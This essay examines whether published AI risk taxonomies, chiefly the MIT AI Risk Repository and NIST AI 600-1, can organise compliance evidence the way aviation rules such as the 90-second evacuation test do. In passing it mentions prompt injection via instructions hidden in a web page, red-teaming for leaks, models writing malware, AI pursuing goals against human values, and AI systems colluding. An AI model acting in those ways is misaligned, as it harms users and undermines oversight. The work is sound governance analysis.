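# Published AI risk taxonomies: how far they agree and whether compliance evidence can be keyed to them

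## What a list must provide for compliance evidence

An AI risk taxonomy is a published, structured list that sorts the risks of artificial intelligence into named categories. Universities, governments, auditors and AI companies publish them, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 now exist. Some name a handful of risks and others more than a thousand, but almost all of them only name risks. Some auditors and regulators now want to use them for the stricter job of organising compliance evidence, which is the tests, analyses and documents that a developer offers to show that its product meets a requirement. A requirement here is a statement that an assessor can find met or not met. Aviation has organised evidence around requirements for decades, and one of its rules shows what the job involves.

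### One rule for an airliner

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers of aeroplanes with more than 44 passenger seats to show that a full aeroplane, crew included, can be evacuated to the ground within 90 seconds under simulated emergency conditions. The rule, paragraph (c) of *§ 25.803 Emergency evacuation* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a live demonstration unless the FAA finds that analysis combined with testing would give equivalent data. The European version, which comes just after *CS 25.801 Ditching* in the EU Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) specifications, has the same time limit and allows the same two methods.

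*Appendix J to Part 25* sets the conditions of the evacuation demonstration. Outside light must be very dim at the start, at no more than 0.3 foot-candles. At least 40 percent of the passengers are female, at least 35 percent are over 50, and three life-size dolls stand in for infants. Hand baggage and blankets lie in the aisles. Only one exit from each pair is in use, and nobody on board knows beforehand which one. Nobody may have taken part in a similar test in the past six months. Timing ends when the last person reaches the ground.

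Even a failed test produces a usable answer. The FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012) gives the example of a manufacturer that wants approval for 440 passengers but gets only 420 out in time. The regulator may then approve up to 420 passengers once it has seen why the test failed. The FAA first required demonstrations from airlines in 1965, with a time limit of two minutes. In 1967 it extended the requirement to manufacturers and set the limit at 90 seconds for both.

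None of this proves that everyone would get out of a burning aircraft, and the FAA does not intend it to. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* points out that one exit of each pair may be unavailable in a real accident, and asks regulators to consider where the test falls short. But every manufacturer faces the same test, so a regulator can compare the results.

The evacuation rule is one of many requirements in aircraft certification. Under the European procedure that opens with EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, a manufacturer submits a certification programme that describes the design, its intended use and its operating limits, such as weights, altitudes and runway conditions. The programme should include a compliance checklist that pairs each requirement with a means of compliance, which is the type of demonstration used, and the supporting documents. EASA has ten codes for means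 of compliance, including MC0, which includes a plain compliance statement, MC2 (calculation), MC6 (flight tests) and MC9 (equipment qualification).

The FAA's *Enhanced Project Specific Certification Plan (ePSCP) Guide* (2021) includes a sample table. Its first row lists rule 25.21, the rule's amendment number, the codes for test and analysis, a report number and the name of the engineer who will review the showing of compliance. The applicant shows compliance, and the FAA or its delegate then makes a finding of compliance. Most of the table's value is that anyone can read down the columns and spot an empty cell. If a design has a novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes a special condition and adds it to the rules for that aircraft.

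### Why general-purpose AI has no such list

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines these models by contrast with software that specialises in a single function. An aircraft manufacturer fills in the field for intended use at the start, but that field has no useful answer for a general-purpose model, because the same model writes software, summarises case law and chats with lonely people. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, assessors can calculate a narrow system's accuracy against a task fixed in advance, while open-ended output has no settled standard of correctness.

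The operating conditions have no boundary either. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that this makes the risk of general models "intractable" to evaluate, because there are too many applications and each brings its own risks. She compared this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and no method exists for approving "generic" vehicles. She proposed borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars, whose engineers declare the conditions in which the system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city in the rain. Similarly, assessors would do a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model.

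That would work well for a hospital that buys a model to draft discharge letters. It helps less with the dangers that worry governments most, since someone who wants help with a weapon will not keep to the declared use. European regulators have focused on the model itself. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) applies to providers of the most capable models, not to the AI systems that others build from them.

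Engineers also do not agree on what can go wrong. They can work out from a door's drawings how it might jam, but, as Khlaaf notes, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns and not what it learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Existing management standards do not resolve this. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is certifiable, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes its audits as checking whether management processes exist. The same paper reports that even the most mature risk management discipline has excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope.

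### Taxonomies as the substitute

The most explicit proposal comes from Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, an AI auditing company. They organise the audit around a taxonomy. Each entry gets its own test protocol, auditors tag each finding with the entry's identifier, and a table links the entries to 18 outside frameworks. Evidence about leaked personal data would then count towards seven frameworks at once, at least "at the conceptual level". Eticas publishes the names and definitions of its established risks but keeps nearly all of its test designs and severity thresholds private.

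Others take parts of the same approach. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) proposes a unified taxonomy so that an organisation can keep one set of evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the EU AI Act, though he accepts that a voluntary certificate cannot replace legal conformity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes scoping outside audits by four key risk categories. The EU Code already requires its signatories to assess four specified risks every time, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

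Khlaaf had already objected that collections of possible harms do not capture how a harm applies to a specific system, how probable it is, or how to find it. Whether her objection holds for a given list depends on what the list contains, and the terms for describing those contents need some care.

### What an entry can name

An entry is one named item at the lowest level of a taxonomy, such as "Data Privacy" in NIST AI 600-1, a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Entries can name quite different kinds of thing:

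- A harm is damage done. A stranger gets a woman's home address from a chatbot and turns up at her door.
- A hazard is a source of possible damage, like the copy of her address in the model's training text. Khlaaf distinguishes a hazard from a risk, which also takes in how likely the damage is and how severe.
- A capability is something a model can do. In one competition that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
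- A propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model that can look up real court cases may still tend to invent them.
- A control is a measure against a risk, such as a filter that blocks any answer containing a private address.

An acceptance criterion is the value or condition that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. In a hypothetical case, a regulator might tolerate at most one leaked address in 10,000 attempts.

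The distinctions matter because each kind needs its own evidence. Testing for a capability requires testers who try as hard as they can to elicit it, while testing for a propensity requires observing how the model behaves without that pressure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that catalogues list "dataset bias" (a mechanism), "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause) side by side. An assessor could not tell whether those three entries were three risks or one.

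Two documents can also use the same term for different risks. In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for the effects of widespread deployment, including job losses.

### Five conditions

The evacuation rule implies five conditions that a list must meet before it can organise evidence. These conditions were drawn up for this comparison. No regulator or standards body has adopted them, and most taxonomy publishers never set out to meet them.

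1. The list has an end. An applicant can finish a checklist only if there is a last row. Aviation rules do change, but EASA keeps the set that it notifies to an applicant in force while the application lasts, which for a large aeroplane is five years. By contrast, the law firm summary BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's appendix of systemic risks as non-exhaustive. A developer could work through every item in such a list and still not know whether it had finished.

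2. Its entries are distinct. Where two entries overlap, one test may count twice, or two teams may each assume that the other has the matter in hand. This does not require one test per row, since EASA lets a single group of activities support several requirements. It does require that an assessor can tell which row a failure belongs to. Granularity, meaning how finely a list divides risks, comes in here. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split any entry that needs two test methods and merge any two that auditors would always test together, and they end up with 70.

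3. Each entry can be tested, by some procedure that could come out badly. Paragraph (a) of the evacuation rule asks for means of "rapid evacuation" and gives no number. Paragraph (c) turns that into something a team can run in an afternoon. A typical taxonomy entry is vaguer than paragraph (a), because a phrase like "loss of control" does not even state what has to be true. Aviation does tolerate some judgement here: EASA classes a demonstration as complex if the requirement turns on a word like "suitable", and may then check the evidence more closely. AI has a further difficulty, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap: results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

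4. Each entry has an acceptance criterion, and somebody fixes it before the results come in. Without the 90 seconds, the FAA could not have made anything of 420 passengers out of 440. CSET's account of the EU Code has developers repeat their assessment until every risk they have identified is at an acceptable level. Evidence can settle that only if "acceptable" already has a value.

5. Someone has the authority to maintain the list and enforce it. The FAA can amend a rule, add a special condition or refuse the certificate. The Code's chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with obligations that are themselves law, which is a weaker position, though not an empty one.

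A regulator could repair some of these failures by attaching thresholds and penalties to someone else's list, but closing an open-ended list or separating overlapping entries means writing a different list.

### The lists

The table shows the lists compared. The count for MIT comes from Galdon Clavell and colleagues, and the count for NIST comes from Dhiman. MIT's entries are individual risks taken from other people's documents, while NIST's are broad areas, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

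| List | Publisher | Date | Entries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Researchers at MIT | First release 2024, with updates since | Over 1,700 | Collect the risks that existing documents name |
| NIST AI 600-1 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | July 2024 | 12 | Guide organisations, voluntarily, in managing generative AI |
| Systemic risk list in the EU Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | July 2025 | 4 specified, plus any others the provider identifies | Help providers of the most capable models comply with the EU AI Act |
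| Developers' safety frameworks | AI companies, 12 of which published or updated one in 2025 | Varies | Varies by company | Describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable |

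## Reading the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of AI risks with two classification schemes. Researchers at MIT FutureTech released it in August 2024 with colleagues at the University of Queensland and elsewhere. They collected risks that other people had already named, because two documents could both list "privacy" and mean different harms. They did not try to decide which risks matter. The journal article *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks.

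### From 17,288 records to 43 documents

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that preceded the article, describes the method step by step. Most of the detailed results come from its April 2025 revision.

The team looked for documents that propose a structured classification of AI risks across several sectors and countries. It left out documents about a single sector such as healthcare, a single type of risk or a single tool such as the image generator DALL-E, and anything not in English. On 4 April 2024 it searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for texts that combined a term for AI with a word like "framework" or "taxonomy" and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search and later suggestions produced 17,288 records.

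Two authors screened titles and abstracts. In a trial, they separately judged the same 23 articles and agreed on 21. A program called ASReview then learned from their decisions and put the most promising records first, so that they could stop when they were no longer finding relevant ones. They screened 7,945 records, leaving 9,343 unscreened.

That shortcut nearly made the team miss a key paper. The team had named four papers that any good search should find, and the program's first model ranked one of them several thousand places down. A second model ranked it among the first two records. The team accepts that it may still have missed documents.

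The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository includes 43 of the 91 texts read in full. Of these 43, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and nine from experts, so a keyword search alone would have missed about half.

The Repository has since grown through recommendations. The team asks included authors what is missing, takes suggestions through a public form, and screens them. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. The Repository's contents therefore depend partly on who has heard of the project.

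The 2025 revision of the Repository includes little from the most influential AI companies, with exceptions such as Google DeepMind and ByteDance, and this affects any comparison with other lists. A comparison with NIST's list also partly compares that list with itself, because NIST AI 600-1 has been one of the Repository's sources since the update described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024).

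### What counts as one risk

Five authors copied the risks into a spreadsheet. For each one they recorded the source's own name and description, with the page number, so a reader can trace any row back to the original passage. They tried not to interpret the risks, so bad wording in a source carries over into the database.

The total of 1,725 is closer to a count of mentions than a count of distinct risks. The team counted categories and sub-categories alike, so entries range from "Privacy risks" to "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". A risk named in ten documents appears ten times, and three of the sources are successive papers from one group at DeepMind. Some of the mentions are not risks. In the 2025 revision, the team excluded 87 of 1,612 entries from its causal analysis because they did not fit its definition of risk, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence"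 connected with developing or deploying AI.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history of the four versions:

| Version | Date | Source documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725, by the journal article's count |

The project's announced additions are rounded and do not quite add up to these totals, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page still gives the older figure of more than 1,600. Any citation of a total should therefore include the repository version.

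The number of entries shows no sign of levelling off. The nine documents in the latest update added about 200 entries, or roughly 22 each, compared with 18 per document in the first version. The database therefore fails the first of the five conditions, that the list has an end, though it was never meant to meet it. The categories above the entries have hardly changed, with 23 subdomains in 2024 and 24 now. These subdomains are the best candidates in the Repository for a set of headings for evidence.

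### Two older taxonomies, rebuilt

The team produced its categories by "best-fit framework synthesis", in which researchers choose the published framework that best suits their material and try to place every item in it. They study the items that do not fit, change the categories to accommodate them, and repeat until no more changes are needed. This is faster than starting from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework influences how researchers interpret everything that follows.

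The MIT AI Risk Repository needed two frameworks because its sources used two kinds of category, and neither fit inside the other. Some sources sorted risks by cause, with categories like "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others listed particular hazards and harms, such as "Noisy Training Data".

To classify causes, the team started from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. It sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight pathways, according to when this happens (before or after deployment) and why (someone's intent, someone's mistake, the environment, or the system itself).

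Coders found "cause" too broad to apply consistently and replaced it with "actor". They also noticed that they were using "environment" whenever nobody in particular was responsible. Later they cut each question down to two main answers and an "other". An expert reviewer then objected that "actor" treats tools as if they were agents, since guns do not act, and the word became "entity". The final Causal Taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

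- Entity: does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or neither clearly?
- Intent: is it an expected result of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or unspecified?
- Timing: does it occur before deployment, after deployment, or at no clearly stated time?

An expert also suggested recording severity and probability, which policymakers would care about. The team left that for future work.

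The team started its classification of hazards and harms from a six-area taxonomy of language-model risks, published in 2022 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. One author tried it on 100 risks from the database. Technical failures, attacks on AI systems and races between developers did not fit well, so the team added a seventh area and several subcategories. After a second batch of 100, the team broadened labels that made sense only for language models and added AI welfare.

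The team made the last change after the same author had coded the remaining 577 risks. The subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" had covered both what systems do and what they are able to do, so the team moved capabilities into a new subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The coders separated propensity from capability because the sources had combined them. The April 2025 revision added a 24th subdomain for risks from AI systems that interact with each other, such as collusion.

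The resulting Domain Taxonomy has seven domains:

| Domain | Subdomains | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
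| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | Governance failure |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness |

Some of the 24 subdomains could not be headings in a developer's compliance file. "Governance failure" means that regulation and oversight do not keep up with AI development. A developer can produce evidence about its own oversight, but it cannot show that a country's laws are adequate. "Competitive dynamics" has the same problem, because it describes a race between two or more companies. An assessor who wanted to use the subdomains would first have to separate those that describe a product from those that describe the world around it.

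### One risk, classified twice

Slattery and colleagues illustrate Yampolskiy's scheme with the example of someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain, which falls under danger on purpose, after deployment. In the Causal Taxonomy, the same case is classified as human, intentional and post-deployment. In the Domain Taxonomy, it belongs to "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", under malicious actors.

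Suppose a voter asks a chatbot an ordinary question about a candidate, and the chatbot makes up a criminal conviction. The false sentence could be word for word the same as in the first case, but the classification differs on nearly every count: AI, unintentional, post-deployment, and "False or misleading information" under misinformation.

The separation is useful for evidence, because the first case calls for a capability test and the second for a propensity test.

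Real entries are seldom this clear-cut. Slattery and colleagues state that their domains are not mutually exclusive, and they give AI-generated disinformation as an example that fits both misinformation and malicious use. The coders still had to pick the single most relevant category, so a reader who filters the database for misinformation will miss disinformation filed elsewhere. If a developer filed its test reports the same way, the misinformation heading could look empty when the relevant test was under malicious use.

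The subdomains are also broad. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" covers propaganda campaigns, malicious surveillance and automated censorship. A model could refuse every request for propaganda and still be very good at identifying dissidents from a set of messages. An assessor would not learn much about the rest of the subdomain from one test result.

### What the causal results measure

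The team could place 1,390 of the 1,612 risks in the 2025 revision in the Causal Taxonomy. The shares were:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human 39% | AI 41% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 34% | Unintentional 35% | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment 13% | Post-deployment 62% | 25% |

The most common combination was a human intentionally causing a risk after deployment (18%), followed by an AI system unintentionally causing one after deployment (15%).

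These are shares of what authors have written and don't measure how much harm people or AI systems cause. They also depend on phrasing. If a source described bias with words like "the model generates", the coders attributed the risk to AI, even where the source's authors probably blamed the developers. The shares also depend on which documents are included. In the 2024 version, the split was 51% AI and 34% human. Adding 22 documents cut AI's share by ten percentage points, which could have happened without any change in AI itself.

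The "other" column is more informative for writing requirements. Summing the published combinations shows that only about half of the classified risks have a definite answer to all three questions. Another 135 risks had too little information to be classified.

Some of this is vagueness in the sources. In one entry, external tools "present trustworthiness and privacy issues" to applications built on language models, with no indication of whether anyone intends the problem. But "other" also covers risks that clearly fit both options. Generative models use a great deal of electricity both in training and after release, so the coders filed that risk under "other" for timing. An early draft of the scheme had separate codes for "both" and "unclear". The team merged them to keep the scheme simple, so the published shares don't show how much of the "other" column is due to vagueness.

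The vagueness would be a problem in some subdomains, such as exposure to toxic content. There, the sources attributed 82% of the risks to AI, but intent was coded as "other" for 64%. An evaluator needs to know which kind of case is meant, because a chatbot that insults a customer who asked about a refund has a different fault from one that writes slurs after a user spends an hour trying to make it do so. Most of the source texts don't make this clear. The sources were much more definite about cyberattacks and weapons, where 76% of the risks had a human cause and 85% were intentional.

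### Limits that the authors state

Slattery and colleagues openly acknowledge the repository's weak points. In the original procedure, one person extracted each risk and another classified it. Since the second version, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a single author has done both and has taken unclear cases to the team. The agreement figures in the preprint concern which documents to include. Because only one person classifies each risk, nobody can calculate how often a second person would have chosen a different category. This gap is serious because the domains overlap, as Slattery and colleagues say themselves, and many of the judgments are close. Two people could close it with fairly little work by independently classifying a random sample of a few hundred entries.

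The vagueness of the repository's sources also limits it. Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly define "risk", and their definitions differ. One uses "the impact of uncertainty on objectives", which could include good effects as well as bad ones. Several others combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and one multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Twenty-five documents do not explain their method in any detail, and 26 do not specify what type of AI they mean.

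The database also has no information on how likely a risk is or how bad it would be, so Khlaaf's objection to collections of harms applies in full, as the team concedes. The team adds that the database does not distinguish a step on the way to harm, such as a poorly trained model, from the harm itself. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticized catalogues that list mechanisms beside outcomes, and the Repository has the same mixture because its sources do. Including a risk does not mean that the team endorses it.

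All of this is acceptable in a literature review. The Repository is a very good source for learning which risks people have worried about and where they wrote about them. But an entry is not evidence that an authority has examined the risk and found it important.

### What an auditor can take from it

The authors hope that auditors will use the repository. In the preprint they ask who decides which risks an audit covers, and who decides when a system has been shown to pose one. They argue that a serious audit needs objective and legally tenable standards for the second decision, because the parties can disagree about whether a vaguely defined risk is present. They say their framework does not supply "criteria for when a system should be determined to pose" these risks, but offers a shared understanding of AI risks, which they call a prerequisite for such standards.

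"Prerequisite" is probably too strong. A regulator could write a requirement about leaked home addresses, with a test and a limit, without agreeing with anybody about the other 23 subdomains. But it could not then claim that its requirements covered everything important. The Repository helps with that claim, since an auditor can go through the subdomains and ask for a reason wherever the scope of an audit leaves one out. This works reasonably well for deciding what an audit should cover, but it doesn't provide criteria for judging what is covered.

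The project's own descriptions are consistent with this modest role. In its guidance for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls its datasets research resources and decision-support tools, and asks assistants not to present them as legal or safety advice. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) describe a web tool that connects the project's datasets through the domain taxonomy, and write that auditors can pull "targeted evidence" into their assessments. They mean background on a type of risk, such as past incidents and relevant regulations, which would not show whether a particular model meets a requirement.

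Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, used the Repository to develop its own risk taxonomy. On the *About Us* page, its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, calls the Repository a "structured starting point" for that work. The company's framework has over 80 risk scenarios and more than 100 controls. This is a much shorter list than the Repository's, and any assessor would have to shorten it in roughly the same way.

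An assessor who uses the subdomains directly should also note the version, because the numbers have changed. In the 2025 preprint, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and scams, but the project's current page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps them. A developer that tagged its malware tests "4.2" in 2025 would now appear to have filed them under fraud. The FAA's sample compliance table has a column for each rule's amendment number, and a file organised by the Repository would need a similar column for the version.

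## Reading NIST AI 600-1

NIST AI 600-1 lists only 12 risks, but unlike the MIT Repository, it also suggests 212 actions developers can take to deal with them.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1) extends an older framework with the same main title, so the two are easy to confuse. The older framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. AI 600-1 followed in July 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. It is a profile, which adapts the framework to one technology or setting, in this case generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video.

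The framework divides risk management into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out in detail:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and build a culture that takes risk seriously.
- Map: work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
- Manage: decide how to respond to the risks and deal with incidents.

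Each function has numbered subcategories written as outcomes. Measure 2.5, for example, begins "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable". It looks like a requirement but is only about as specific as "rapid evacuation" in paragraph (a) of the aviation rule.

### Twelve risks of five kinds

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but it gives no figures for either in any of its twelve entries. Each entry has a name, a definition and up to about a page of explanation. The table shortens the definitions. Its last column sorts the entries by the kind of thing they name, which is not NIST's classification. An information hazard here means content or know-how that is dangerous because of what someone could do with it.

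| Risk | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Information hazard |
| 2. Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently and that may mislead users | Model failure |
| 3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement, hate, or advice on self-harm and crime | Harm |
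| 4. Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data | Harm |
| 5. Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the heavy computing that models need | Harm |
| 6. Harmful bias and homogenization | Stereotypes, worse performance for some groups, or outputs that are too alike | Model failure |
| 7. Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally entangled with it | Condition of use |
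| 8. Information integrity | Easier production of misleading content, including disinformation campaigns | Information hazard |
| 9. Information security | Easier hacking with AI's help, and new ways to attack AI systems | Information hazard |
| 10. Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets | Harm |
| 11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Easier production of abusive sexual imagery, including of children | Harm |
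| 12. Value chain and component integration | Third-party data or components that nobody has vetted properly or can trace | Condition of supply |

Several of these risks could be grouped differently. Harmful bias, for example, is both a harm and a failure. NIST also used more than one principle, and writes that it labelled each risk by its outcome, object or source.

NIST AI 600-1 covers risks that need different kinds of evidence. A tester can count how often a model invents a citation, but testing the model alone can't assess the human-AI configuration risk, which depends on how people use the model, such as whether a radiologist relying on it stops looking at the scans. For value chain risks, much of the evidence is documentation of where a dataset came from.

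The information security entry covers both whether a model helps an attacker break into other systems and whether an attacker can subvert the model itself, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and a single grade for information security would not show the difference.

The entries also overlap. When the chatbot makes up a criminal conviction for an election candidate, the false claim is a confabulation. It also fits information integrity, where NIST includes unintentional falsehoods that stem from confabulation. It arguably fits data privacy too, since NIST warns there about false inferences and gives criminal convictions as an example of sensitive information. An assessor could file the claim under any of the three, so the list fails the second condition, that its entries are distinct. In a footnote,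 NIST suggests sorting the risks into malfunctions, misuse and effects on society, and data privacy appears under all three.

NIST left speculative risks from more advanced future systems off its list and wrote that later versions may add entries. The evidence in NIST AI 600-1 dates from mid-2024, when studies had found that language models gave would-be biological attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. That finding is not reliable evidence about a model released in 2026.

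### How actions attach to risks

NIST arranges the actions by framework subcategory, not by risk. MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third action under Measure 2.5. The prefixes GV, MP and MG mark the other three functions. NIST lists tags beside each action for the risks it addresses. MS-2.3-004, which recommends a purpose-built testing environment, has seven tags.

A user who wants every action for one risk has to filter 212 rows by tag. More than 70 actions are tagged information integrity, but only four are tagged environmental impacts. The public working group that informed the document concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from). Many of the actions tagged information integrity are about provenance.

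Some of the tags look like mistakes. MS-2.10-001 recommends red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, to see whether it reveals personal information or people's locations. NIST puts this action under the subcategory for privacy risk but leaves off the data privacy tag. An auditor who filtered by that tag would miss probably the most relevant privacy test in the document. Another action has a tag for "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks.

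### Confabulation in a hospital

NIST's full explanation of confabulation covers false statements, output that diverges from the user's input, and output that contradicts something the model generated earlier in the same context. NIST attributes the problem to the way models predict likely next words, since a likely sentence can be false. Its example of the danger is a made-up summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

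Eighteen actions carry the confabulation tag: three under govern, none under map, ten under measure and five under manage. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters from patient records and follows three of the measure actions. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

1. MS-2.5-003 is to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output. The hospital has the model draft 200 letters and link each statement to an entry in the patient's record. Staff check the links and find that nine letters, or 4.5%, cite an entry that does not exist.
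2. MS-2.13-001 is to estimate the error in a metric and show that it captures the intended concept. A doctor reads 50 of the letters in full and finds three that give the wrong dose, although every link is genuine. The link check therefore misses some confabulations.
3. MS-4.2-002 is to evaluate the system in real-world scenarios. One ward uses the model for a month, and doctors correct each letter before it goes out and log what they changed.

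At the end the hospital has an error rate of 4.5% from 200 checked letters, a rough idea of how much that rate understates the problem, and a month of corrections. All of this is useful, but the hospital still does not know whether 4.5% is acceptable, because NIST gives no figure to compare it with.

NIST leaves that figure to the hospital. GV-1.3-002 suggests setting minimum thresholds for the decision to deploy, and MG-3.2-009 suggests retraining or withdrawing a pre-trained model that performs outside "defined limits". If this hospital sets its limit at 5%, the model passes, but a second hospital with identical results and a 1% limit would reject it. Both would have followed NIST's suggestions. None of the suggested actions under the confabulation tag calls for choosing the limit before seeing the results.

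Filtering by tag also hides two obviously useful actions, comparing output with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001) and using fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003). Both are tagged only for information integrity.

### What the actions call for

None of the 212 actions, including those for confabulation, contains a numerical limit. A required result would most likely appear among the 72 measure actions, but 58 of these call only for an activity, with verbs like "document", "evaluate" and "conduct". The other 14 call for the user to verify something, which is closer to a requirement because an assessor could check whether it is true.

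Some of the 14 would be easy to settle. MS-1.3-003 is to verify that the people running feedback exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model, which an assessor could check against a staff list. MS-2.6-006 is closer to what a regulator wants to know. It is to verify that systems "properly handle" requests that could lead to cyberattacks or weapons, but NIST does not define "properly", so two assessors could read the same transcripts and disagree.

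The subcategories are more demanding than the actions beneath them. Measure 2.6 calls for a system "demonstrated to be safe", whose remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear. An auditor could turn that into a requirement if somebody had set the tolerance. The 2023 framework covers setting it in Map 1.5, but AI 600-1 has no actions under Map 1.5. It does suggest, in GV-1.3-006, that organisations re-evaluate their existing tolerances.

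An assessor could still check, for most of the 212 actions, whether an organisation carried them out. This would be evidence about management, much like the evidence in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But a company that red-teamed its model, found that it writes working malware for anyone who asks, and documented this thoroughly would have done what MS-2.7-007 suggests. Other actions cover responding to risks above the organisation's tolerance, but whether they apply depends on the tolerance the company set.

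### Why NIST left the numbers out

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework, which NIST is now revising on White House orders, as voluntary, independent of sector and use, and suitable for organisations of all sizes. Writing one limit for all these organisations would be very hard. A confabulation limit that suits a hospital would make no sense for a studio that generates fantasy landscapes, and NIST notes that invented content can be desirable in images, audio and video.

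NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) also reports a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and warns that people can oversimplify or game the measures. It advises organisations to follow their sector's existing rules on risk tolerance, so a hospital's limit might come from a health regulator. Where there are no such rules, it advises them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. These are good reasons for not publishing a number in 2023, but they don't help an assessor who needs one.

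In the framework's online playbook, NIST also invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. This is sensible for a guide, but it would not work for a compliance checklist. An empty cell in a table of NIST's actions might only mean that the company chose not to take that action, whereas in the FAA's table it means that something is missing.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which argues that deploying high-risk AI should require formal permission, objects that the framework has no thresholds, decision rules or outcomes. An organisation could follow it completely and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates. The objection also applies to the profile. NIST would probably agree, since it never presented either document as a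 licence.

The same limitation affects people who try to build on the profile. *LAAF* (2026) proposes an accountability architecture for applications that use language models, and aligns its layers with NIST's four functions rather than with individual controls because NIST maps its actions to functions. Two products could both align with "measure" this way without sharing a single test. *LAAF* adds that NIST's framework has gained practical force from federal procurement guidance and references in state legislation, but neither supplies the missing limits.

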